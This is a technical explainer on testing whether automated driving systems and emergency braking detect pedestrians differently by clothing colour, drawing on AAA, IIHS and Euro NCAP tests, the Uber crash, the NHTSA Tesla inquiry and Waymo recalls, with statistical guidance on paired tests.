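At night, the four cars together avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs when it wore standard clothes and 13 of 20 when it wore high-visibility clothes. The totals were similar, but the Accord braked in three of its five night runs when the dummy wore standard clothes and in none when it wore high-visibility clothes.

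Five runs with each type of clothing are weak evidence alone. If clothing had no effect and the Accord would have braked in three of the ten runs regardless, all three would fall among the standard-clothing runs about one time in 12. Chance is a less likely explanation because the CR-V, another Honda, had also failed to brake for reflective clothing in the IIHS test.

The order of the runs is another weakness. AAA always tested standard clothing first, and its night sessions began about an hour after sunset. If the sky was still getting darker, or the cameras were getting dirtier, the high-visibility runs would have taken place in worse conditions. Testing the outfits in random order would have spread these effects across them.

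AAA also published the distance at which each car warned the driver and braked, which is much more informative than a count of collisions. At night the Camry began braking, on average, 13.02 metres from the dummy in standard clothes and 13.01 metres from it in high-visibility clothes. The braking point varied so little between runs that even five runs in each outfit are enough to rule out a clothing effect of much more than a metre, which the car covers in about a tenth of a second. High-visibility clothes probably helped the Malibu, which gave its warning at 14.3 metres on average, compared with 10.8 metres for standard clothes, leaving out one standard-clothing run in which it gave no warning.

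Collision counts from driver assistance don't carry over to an ADS because they can depend on how the driver responds to a warning, and a driverless vehicle has nobody to respond. In the Tesla's daytime tests with the dummy in standard clothes, the car warned the driver every time but never applied its emergency brakes. It avoided the dummy three times because the test driver lifted off the accelerator after the warning and regenerative braking slowed the car.

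Manufacturers have greatly improved night braking. When AAA tested earlier versions of the same four models in 2019, none braked for the dummy in any of 16 night runs. But AAA had confirmed with Honda that the 2024 Accord had the company's most current system, so Honda's improvement did not yet extend to pedestrians in high-visibility clothing.

### What the standard dummies wear

Official tests usually hold clothing constant, so they can't detect a problem like the Accord's. Carrier Management reports that the dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the night version of that test. Kidd and Spivey warn that strict specifications for dummies may encourage manufacturers to design their software too narrowly around those specifications, and recommend testing with other clothes.

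Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, has added variations called "robustness layers" to its standard test scenarios. It did so because, as Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, systems tuned to narrow test conditions can score well and then do worse after small, realistic changes. A working draft listed reflective and dark clothing among the possible variations for pedestrians.

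The tests don't seem to vary clothing yet. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) still specifies an adult dummy built to a 2018 international standard. For frontal collisions, Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) has headings for speed, starting position, clutter, obstruction and glare, but none for clothing. Even if clothing were added, all the robustness layers together make up only about 10% of the frontal collision score.

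### Comparing pedestrians in a simulator

A simulator can repeat a scene exactly and produce thousands of scenes without putting a car on a track. In *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) used the driving simulator CARLA to check whether a pedestrian's appearance was the reason a vision model handled that pedestrian badly. Their 7,394 images contained 24,424 usable pedestrians, each a copy of one of CARLA's numbered 3D figures.

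The vision model labelled every pixel in an image. The researchers scored each pedestrian by how closely the labelled shape overlapped the true one, with 1 for a perfect match. Pedestrian figures 9 and 23 had the lowest average scores, 0.16 to 0.20 below the four best, so the model could have had a real weakness in labelling either one.

To find out, the researchers compared like with like:

1. They took each pedestrian in the smaller of two groups, for example all copies of figure 9.
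2. They found the most similar pedestrian in the other group, judging by distance, how much of the body was visible, the number of pixels, the size of the box around the body and its horizontal position.
3. They discarded pairs that were not similar enough.
4. They averaged the difference in score over the remaining pairs.

The table shows how far the two weak figures were behind each of the strong ones, before and after matching.

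| Strong figure | Figure 9, all | Figure 9, matched | Figure 23, all | Figure 23, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 24 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 26 | 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Figure 9's gap almost vanished. The figure had simply appeared in harder circumstances, and copies of figures 4, 24 and 26 in similar circumstances scored only about 0.4, against about 0.6 for the other copies. Adding more pictures of figure 9 to the training data would probably have wasted effort. Figure 23's gap didn't shrink, so the likely cause was something about the figure itself.

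This is good evidence about figure 9 but less conclusive about figure 23. The matching didn't account for light or background, and either could have differed between the groups. The researchers also left out the most dangerous cases, pedestrians the model had missed completely. They tested the model on the same images used to train it. A figure has a body and a face as well as clothes, so the result doesn't show that figure 23's clothing was the cause.

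A direct swap would be a stronger test than matching. The evaluator would render a scene with one jacket, change only the jacket's colour and render it again. Gannamaneni and colleagues chose matching because they thought creating new scenes for a large number of pedestrians would take too much computing. Testing a single suspected feature takes less, because each scene needs only two versions.

Exact pairs also make the statistics much more sensitive. Imagine 1,000 scenes, each rendered with a green and an orange jacket:

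| | Orange detected | Orange missed |
|---|---|---|
| Green detected | 930 | 25 |
| Green missed | 5 | 40 |

The detector missed 6.5% of the orange jackets and 4.5% of the green ones. If these were two separate sets of 1,000 scenes, a difference this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. But the scenes were paired, with only the jacket colour changed, and in 970 pairs the colour made no difference. In the other 30, the detector missed only the orange jacket 25 times and only the green one 5 times. If colour didn't matter, those 30 would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 3,000 tests.

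### Recolouring real images

Evaluators can also make pairs from real photographs by recolouring only the jacket, then run the detector on both versions. The edit has to preserve the folds and shadows, or the detector may react to flaws in the edit instead of the jacket's colour. To check for this, evaluators can recolour some jackets to their original colour and see whether the editing alone changes the results.

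Image-generating models can produce pedestrians in any clothes. *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2025) uses text prompts to generate pedestrians in various palettes, such as bold reds, oranges and yellows, but its images are for software that describes what pedestrians look like, not for testing whether a vehicle detects them. Two pictures generated from two prompts will usually differ in pose, face and background as well as colour, so an evaluator would have to make the model change only the jacket.

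A company can also replay its own recordings, recolouring a pedestrian's jacket in every frame of the camera video, leaving the lidar and radar data unchanged, and running the driving software on both the original and the edited version. This shows whether the software detects the pedestrian later when the jacket is orange. It can't fully show whether the vehicle would have hit them, because once the software brakes differently from the original drive, the recording no longer matches what the cameras would record. From that point, a simulator has to generate the views.

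*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of ADS testing in industry, covers a simulation study that put a specially designed pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt to make an ADS drive unsafely. Practitioners told the reviewers that they had seen similar problems in practice, and that clothing colours can cause software to miss part or all of a pedestrian, for instance when the clothes blend into the background. These comments suggest that a paired test of an ADS would be worth running, but they are not evidence of a crash pattern that human driving does not explain, because human drivers also miss pedestrians whose clothes blend into the background.

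### A test for clothing colour

A test of hue needs jackets that differ only in hue, with the same cut, fabric and brightness against the background. The evaluator should measure their brightness on the dummy under each kind of light, because two fabrics that match at noon may not match under a street lamp. The orange jacket should be made with ordinary dye. Fluorescent orange is brighter in daylight than ordinary dyes can be, so a high-visibility jacket needs a separate comparison.

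A reasonable plan might cross four factors:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Jacket | Orange, green, blue, grey |
| Light | Noon, dusk, night with street lamps, night without |
| Background | Bare road, orange cones, green hedge |
| Distance at which the dummy steps out | 25, 40 or 60 metres |

That makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations. Running each one three times gives 432 runs, or 108 for each jacket. At ten minutes a run, the test would take 72 hours of track time.

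Moving cones or waiting for dusk takes much longer than changing a jacket, so a practical team would set up one background, run all four jackets in random order, and then repeat with a new random order. That way, a fading light or a dirty lens will affect every jacket about equally. The team should also fix the number of runs beforehand, because stopping as soon as the results for orange look bad makes a false alarm more likely.

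Testing an ADS requires a different procedure from testing automatic braking. The IIHS and AAA tests used an approach speed of 40 km/h. An ADS should drive itself and choose its own speed, because a good system may slow down early for a person standing near the kerb. If it slows early for the green jacket but not for the orange one, the difference is a result, even if it stops both times.

The evaluator should record at least the distance at which the software first detects the dummy, the distance at which the vehicle starts to brake, the closest it comes to the dummy, and the speed of any impact. Detection distance requires the company's logs. Recording only collisions can hide a serious difference in detection. At full braking on a dry road, a car needs about 7 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 16 metres from 60 km/h. A system that detects a dummy dressed in green at 30 metres and one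 in orange at 12 metres would stop before reaching either dummy at 40 km/h, but would hit the one in orange at 60 km/h.

### How many runs it takes

A vehicle that passes every run may still have a substantial failure rate. After n runs without a failure, the rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence, as it is for a group with no recorded crashes. This limit is about 10% after 30 clean runs and 1% after 300. The approximation is too high when there are very few runs. For the Camry's five clean night runs with high-visibility clothes, the exact limit is 45%, because 0.55⁵ is about 5%, so those runs are far from proof that it handles such clothing reliably.

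Comparing two jackets takes more runs than people tend to expect. If the failure rates are p and q, the number of runs needed with each jacket is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

This gives an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level.

| Failure rate in green | Failure rate in orange | Runs needed with each jacket |
|---|---|---|
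| 10% | 50% | about 17 |
| 5% | 20% | about 73 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 1% | 4% | about 420 |

The plan with 108 runs per jacket would probably detect the first two differences and miss the others. The last row is the most relevant to robotaxis. They should rarely fail such a test in any clothing, but they could still be four times as likely to fail in orange.

Detecting a shift in distance takes fewer runs than detecting a rare failure. Detecting a shift of d metres takes about 15.7 × (s ÷ d)² runs with each jacket, where s is the standard deviation of the distance between runs, in metres. In AAA's night runs, the standard deviation of the Camry's braking distance was about 0.7 metres. If an ADS were as consistent, about nine runs per jacket would detect a shift of one metre, and about 33 would detect half a metre. A sensible evaluator would use the track to look for shifts in distance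 and a simulator to look for rare failures.

These numbers hold only if clothing color has the same effect in every condition. If orange causes problems only at dusk among orange cones, just nine of the 108 runs in orange could reveal it. Even with no failures in those nine runs, the failure rate in that situation could be as high as 28%.

### What can mislead

Dummies don't fully reproduce a pedestrian's size or movement. AAA's dummy had moving limbs, but its platform made it about 3 inches taller, and it crossed at a constant speed. Reflective strips on the joints help human drivers because they move the way a person moves, so software may have less chance to recognise them on a dummy with a stiff or simplified walk. People should not walk in front of a test vehicle, but volunteers can wear the same jackets behind a barrier. The evaluator can then compare the distance at which the system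 detects the volunteers with the distance for the dummy.

A jacket's visible colour also doesn't determine how it looks to every sensor. Automotive lidar uses infrared light, and two fabrics that look equally bright to a person can reflect very different amounts of it, depending on their dyes. Some cameras also pick up infrared. An orange jacket might do worse than a green one because its dye returns a weaker lidar signal. The jacket would still be the cause, but not because of its hue, so another orange jacket might be safe. To avoid wrongly attributing the result to hue, the evaluator can measure each fabric's reflectance at the lidar's wavelength and test several fabrics in each colour.

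Many simulators store a fabric's colour as amounts of red, green and blue, so they can't represent fluorescence or infrared reflection unless engineers add them. Retroreflective strips are particularly hard to simulate because their brightness depends on the angle between the headlights, the strip and the camera. Before relying on a simulator, the evaluator should reproduce some track runs in it and check that it gives the same differences between outfits. If the simulated Mazda brakes for reflective strips when the real one didn't, the simulator is no use for testing them, even if its average collision rate is right.

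No test covers every combination. The 144 combinations in the plan leave out rain, children, bicycles, bags and all but four colours. An evaluator who can't run all 144 could choose 16 that include every pair of settings, such as an orange jacket at dusk or an orange jacket among cones. But the four jackets, four kinds of light and three backgrounds form 48 combinations, so at least 32 of them would go untested, and an orange jacket at dusk among cones could easily be one of them.

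Random selection helps keep manufacturers from preparing only for the combinations they expect. Palao and colleagues describe how Euro NCAP, for some of its robustness layers, has manufacturers predict how their cars will perform and then checks the predictions with randomly chosen tests. A regulator could select clothing at random too, drawing the dummy's outfit from a large wardrobe on the day of the test. Testing 20 outfits would probably catch a system that fails with a third of the wardrobe, but it would often miss one that fails only with a single shade of orange.

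## Tracing a pattern to its cause, or ruling it out

A paired test can show that a vehicle brakes later for a person in an orange jacket than for one in green, but engineers need to know why before they can repair the fault. They can compare the logs of the two runs to find the first step where the runs differ. If the camera images are equally clear but the software detects only the person in green, the fault is in detection. If it detects both people equally early and predicts the same path for both, the difference must arise in planning.

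### Five possible causes

| Cause | What the logs would show | A test that would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training examples | Low confidence for people in orange | Try other rare colours, such as purple, which should do about as badly |
| Learned shortcut | A confident but wrong label, such as "traffic cone" | Keep the jacket and take away the cones, or make the person walk |
| Sensor limit | A weak signal before any software interprets it | Run different detection software on the same readings |
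| Rule in prediction or planning | A correct detection, then a wrong predicted path or no braking | Change only the rule and replay the run |
| Tampered training data | Confident mistakes tied to one narrow detail | Compare with a model trained on separately collected and labelled images |

A shortage of examples can lead a model to rely on colour instead of shape. Suppose the training images contain 9,900 orange cones and 100 people in orange. A model that labelled every orange object a cone would be right 99% of the time, so training would do little to teach it the difference in shape. Few objects on the road are purple, so testing with people in purple can help separate this shortcut from a general shortage of examples in rare colours. If the software detects people in purple well and people in orange badly, the general shortage is unlikely to be the cause. Adding pictures of people in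 orange could help with either problem, so an improvement after retraining doesn't show which one caused the failures.

A wrong label can affect how the vehicle drives even when it has detected the object. If it labels a person as a cone, the prediction software would predict that the person will stay put, because cones don't move, and the planner might route the vehicle close by at full speed.

Rules tend to produce sharp, repeatable failures that depend on where somebody is or how the software has classified them, but they can still produce a crash pattern linked to clothing. For example, a planner might leave less room for people it classifies as road workers, on the assumption that they are watching the traffic. Accurate detection of orange jackets would then put the people wearing them in more danger.

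Someone with access to the training data could tamper with it by adding misleading examples so that the model fails when a particular detail appears. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss the tampering because they rarely include that detail. An innocent labelling mistake could have the same effect, so the failure alone wouldn't prove intent. Investigators would need records of where the images came from and who labelled them.

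### A rule as the cause

The logs from the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018 show how investigators can separate these causes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport crashes, reconstructed the seconds before impact. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
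|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

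The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. The software also didn't assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians away from crosswalks. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. But according to the log, the software never classified her as a pedestrian, so the discarded positions probably mattered more in this crash.

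3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's braking limits. The software suppressed braking for one second after it detected an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Even with that delay, the car would have needed about 62 metres, so a correct prediction at 3.9 seconds would have left enough room to stop.

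Uber changed these rules only after a death, although the test drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians. A 24-hour count after the crash found 66 pedestrians along about 500 feet of the road, though a nearby concert may have raised the number. No pedestrian injuries had been recorded there in the ten years before the crash. The danger was therefore not visible in the crash record, but a review of how the software predicted jaywalkers' paths might have revealed it.

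Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, to allow for jaywalking, and to brake in an emergency without the one-second delay. It then simulated the crash with the new software, which recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time. The company ran this simulation itself, on a single scene, and tested all the changes together. Repeating it with one change at a time would have shown which changes prevented the crash. When Uber returned to public roads, it drove at no more than 25 mph, so those drives couldn't check the fix at the speed of the original crash.

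### A pattern across many crashes

NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot concerns driver assistance, so its findings don't carry over to an ADS, but its methods do. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the agency opened the inquiry in August 2021 after receiving reports, over three and a half years, of 11 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Investigators later dropped one crash because the vehicle the Tesla hit was parked out of traffic with its lights off. They also found six more, for a total of 16.

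The investigators also reviewed 191 crashes of many kinds. They set aside 85, either because something else, such as another vehicle, had caused them or because the data were inconclusive. In about half of the other 106, the main factor was that the driver hadn't responded adequately. Someone who looked only at the 16 emergency-vehicle crashes might have concluded that Autopilot had trouble detecting those vehicles.

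NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes before closing its inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) identifies 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. For 109 of those crashes, investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 it was at least five seconds. The agency concluded that Autopilot didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive. Crashes at emergency scenes had drawn attention to the problem, but the cause was much broader. An excess of crashes involving people in orange might likewise come from a wider fault, such as poor handling of anyone standing still in the road.

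NHTSA's investigators examined what happened in each crash and whether an attentive driver could have avoided it, rather than relying on a simple comparison of crash rates between Tesla and other manufacturers, because the companies learned of crashes in different ways. Tesla learned mainly of crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment. Many other manufacturers relied on customers to report crashes.

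Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 that changed Autopilot's warnings and controls. By May 2024, NHTSA had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the fix, according to its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). With the camera obscured, the agency's test centre also couldn't find a difference in when the warnings began before and after the fix.

Twenty crashes could still be an improvement. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types in about a year before the recall, or roughly 18 a month, compared with about four a month in cars with the fix. But the cars didn't all receive the fix at once, and the later count was preliminary. The agency therefore demanded Tesla's weekly mileage with and without the fix, which it would need to compare the crash rates.

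### Patterns found before anyone was hurt

Waymo's recent recalls show that investigators can act before anyone is injured. In 2025, one of its robotaxis in Georgia stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, past the extended stop arm and near children who were getting off. NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry after that one incident. School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing* quotes the agency's reasoning that similar incidents had probably happened before, given how many miles the fleet had driven.

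Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes vehicles that stopped, or began to stop, for a bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The vehicles had evidently responded to the bus, so the fault probably lay in how the software determined when to go.

Waymo believed its update had made the vehicles better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But Austin's school district reported five more violations that November, after the update. By late January it had documented 23 in all. Education Week (2026) reports that cameras on the buses recorded them. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*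 (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had fixed every vehicle.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. But districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked the company to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, so its vehicles may have met fewer stopped buses than before, which would make the lack of citations weaker evidence. Violations per stopped bus would be more informative. The bus cameras presumably record human drivers too, so they could also supply the baseline for Waymo's claim.

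The flooding recall followed a single event. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. That same day, Waymo restricted where and when its vehicles could drive, and four days later it decided on a recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The restrictions keep vehicles away from roads likely to flood. If no further incidents occur, that would therefore show that the restrictions work, but not that the software handles floods correctly. Waymo was still developing the final fix when it filed the report in May.

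The June recall over motorway construction zones was based on more events. The Washington Times (2026) lists 13 entries into closed zones: one in the Phoenix area on 11 April, five there on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Because these fell on only three dates, an evaluator should treat them as closer to three independent events than to 13. According to NHTSA (2026), the software may have either wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. These faults would arise in different parts of the system and need different repairs.

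*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) reports that Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to motorways on 25 June. After three vehicles entered another closed zone in November, Waymo stopped driving on US motorways and filed a new recall. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents and that Waymo was still working on a remedy. The day it filed the closed-lane recall, Waymo also filed one over how its vehicles respond to police directing traffic, which followed a collision. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488.

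| Case | Events that prompted action | How anyone checked the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, jaywalking pedestrian | 1 death | The company simulated the crash |
| Tesla driver assistance | 11 crashes | NHTSA reviewed new crashes and tested the warnings |
| Waymo, school buses | 1 incident | Bus cameras recorded more violations |
| Waymo, flooded roads | 1 incident | Final fix still pending in May 2026 |
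| Waymo, construction zones | At least 13 entries on 3 dates | Vehicles entered another closed zone in November |

More incidents of the same kind followed both the school-bus and construction-zone fixes. In each case, either the first repair was incomplete or a second fault produced the same behaviour. If a fault in detecting orange clothing recurred, it could injure another pedestrian, so engineers would need to test the repair much more thoroughly before relying on it in traffic.

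### When nobody can name the defect

Koopman points out that a recall usually begins with a specific behaviour or malfunction and a specific remedy. Regulators don't usually recall a car because it crashes more than others for reasons nobody can identify. He imagines a city in which every vehicle drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The roads could become more dangerous, but there might be no specific defect to justify a recall.

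NHTSA's record suggests that for a recall, the agency needs a describable behaviour more than a known cause. Waymo's flooding report leaves the cause blank, yet the recall went ahead on the basis that the vehicle "may slow but not stop". A finding that a fleet hits people in orange four times as often as expected might not trigger a recall by itself, but a paired test could supply an equally clear description, such as "the vehicle brakes late for pedestrians in orange jackets". The agency would not have to wait for engineers to work out whether training data or a sensor was responsible.

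NHTSA also needs less evidence to open an inquiry than to seek a recall. It opened one after a single crash in which a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school in Santa Monica (NHTSA, 2026). During an inquiry, it can demand data like those it demanded from Tesla and use them to identify what the vehicles do wrong to cause an unexplained excess of crashes.

Koopman's concern still holds when excess crashes are spread thinly over many situations. If a fleet were slightly worse at judging gaps, noticing people behind parked cars and reading hand signals, perhaps no single behaviour would stand out. In the Tesla inquiry, too, the agency based its finding on crashes that attentive drivers could have avoided rather than on a high overall crash rate.

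### From a flagged pattern to a repair

An evaluator who finds an excess can work through the following checks, starting with those that cost least.

| Check | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|
| Recording error | People who don't know which clips ended in a crash label the clothing again, and the excess remains |
| Chance | The excess recurs in data collected after the evaluator named the pattern |
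| Confounder | The excess remains among people in similar places, light and poses |
| Shared with human drivers | Human drivers show no such excess under the same conditions |
| Paired test | Changing only the clothing repeatedly changes the result |
| Cause | Changing one part of the system removes the difference |
| Repair | The original scenes and new ones show no meaningful difference, and no other group does worse |

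Small corrections made during the early checks can greatly weaken a finding. Suppose again that a fleet has hit 8 people wearing orange when 2 were expected, which gives a p-value of about 0.1%. The evaluator reviews the video and finds that one of the eight wore red, which lowers the count to 7 and raises the p-value to about 0.5%. A better count of road workers then raises the expected number from 2 to 3, and the p-value rises to about 3%, roughly 30 times its original value.

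The remaining excess would still justify a paired test, because the test doesn't depend on how many people in orange the fleet has hit. If the test shows no difference, the evaluator should replay the original encounters with the software that was running at the time, because the fault may require a combination that the test didn't include, such as an orange jacket, low sun and a van in the background.

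Even a clear result can leave the cause unknown. The IIHS track test found that reflective strips stopped some cars from braking, but the researchers could only suggest why. Engineers could add pictures of people in reflective strips to the training data, but without knowing the cause, they would have to test the fix on a much wider range of clothing.

A company can take precautions before it finishes these checks. Waymo restricted motorway driving in the spring while it was looking for the causes of the construction-zone incidents. If a company keeps the orange fleet away from roadworks, the evaluator has to record when the restriction began, because the restriction would reduce crashes whether or not the software improved.

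### What "ruled out" can mean

A good test can set an upper limit on the extra risk from a named feature, such as clothing, under the conditions tested and in one version of the software. An evaluator can't prove that the feature makes no difference at all.

Suppose a simulator renders 3,000 scenes twice, once with a green jacket and once with an orange one. The detector misses both jackets in 20 scenes, only the green one in 10 and only the orange one in 12. The miss rate is 1.00% for green and 1.07% for orange. The 95% confidence interval for the difference extends up to about 0.37 percentage points, so orange could still raise the miss rate from 1% to almost 1.4%. At that confidence level, the test rules out a relative increase of more than about 40% for this orange jacket, in these scenes, with this release. The result doesn't cover a different orange fabric, a child in the same jacket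 or a scene with orange cones.

This limit applies to detection in single images, not to crashes, so the evaluator should also set a limit on the change in braking distance.

Software updates can make such a conclusion obsolete. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the fault affected releases from 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November, 11 weeks later. If the August release introduced the fault, a test in July could have correctly found no fault, and the fleet would then have driven about 22 million miles with it. To guard against this, companies can keep the paired scenes and rerun them on every release before it reaches the road.

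### Why a rare trigger can escape

Suppose a detector misses anyone wearing an orange jacket with one particular logo, and one pedestrian in 100,000 wears it. A test set of 50,000 pedestrians has about a 61% chance of containing nobody with that logo. If it contains one, the miss will look like any other mistake. But a fleet that passes a million pedestrians a day would encounter about ten such people daily.

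A paired test or a search of labelled images can help only after somebody thinks of the logo as a possible cause. Someone who tampered with the training data could make the cause even harder to find by choosing a detail that is unlikely to appear in any test.

Engineers can look for signs of a fault without knowing what triggers it. One sign is disagreement between sensors, such as a moving, person-sized shape in the lidar data where the camera software finds nobody. Another is an object whose classification keeps changing, as happened before the Uber crash. Reviewing video of such cases could turn up several people with the same logo long before any of them was hit. This method would miss a fault that misled every sensor in the same way, but a printed logo is unlikely to do that.

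### What an outside evaluator needs to see

The public crash reports are poorly suited to this work. Teoh and colleagues classified crashes from the reports' narratives, a method they consider unsustainable as fleets grow. Even a perfect narrative would rarely show whether the software missed a pedestrian or detected her but predicted her path incorrectly.

To trace a pattern to its cause, an outside evaluator would need:

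- the raw camera, lidar and radar data for each crash and for a sample of ordinary encounters
- every detection with its confidence score, including those too weak for the vehicle to act on
- each object's classification and predicted path over time
- the planner's chosen speed and path, and any rule that delayed or prevented braking
- the software and map versions, with the dates of updates and driving restrictions
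- counts of encounters under each version
- a way to run the software again on edited recordings

Uber gave the NTSB enough of this data to reconstruct the crash to a fraction of a second, and Uber itself ran the simulation of the fix. Independent researchers usually have no comparable access. A company could let them work on its own computers, so that trade secrets and video of pedestrians stay within the company. The evaluator should choose which encounters to examine, because a company that selects them could unintentionally leave out the failures.

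Company logs can also be incomplete. NHTSA found crashes involving Autopilot that were missing from Tesla's telemetry, and cameras on school buses recorded Waymo's continuing violations in Austin. An evaluator should therefore compare the logs with police reports, hospital records and roadside video.
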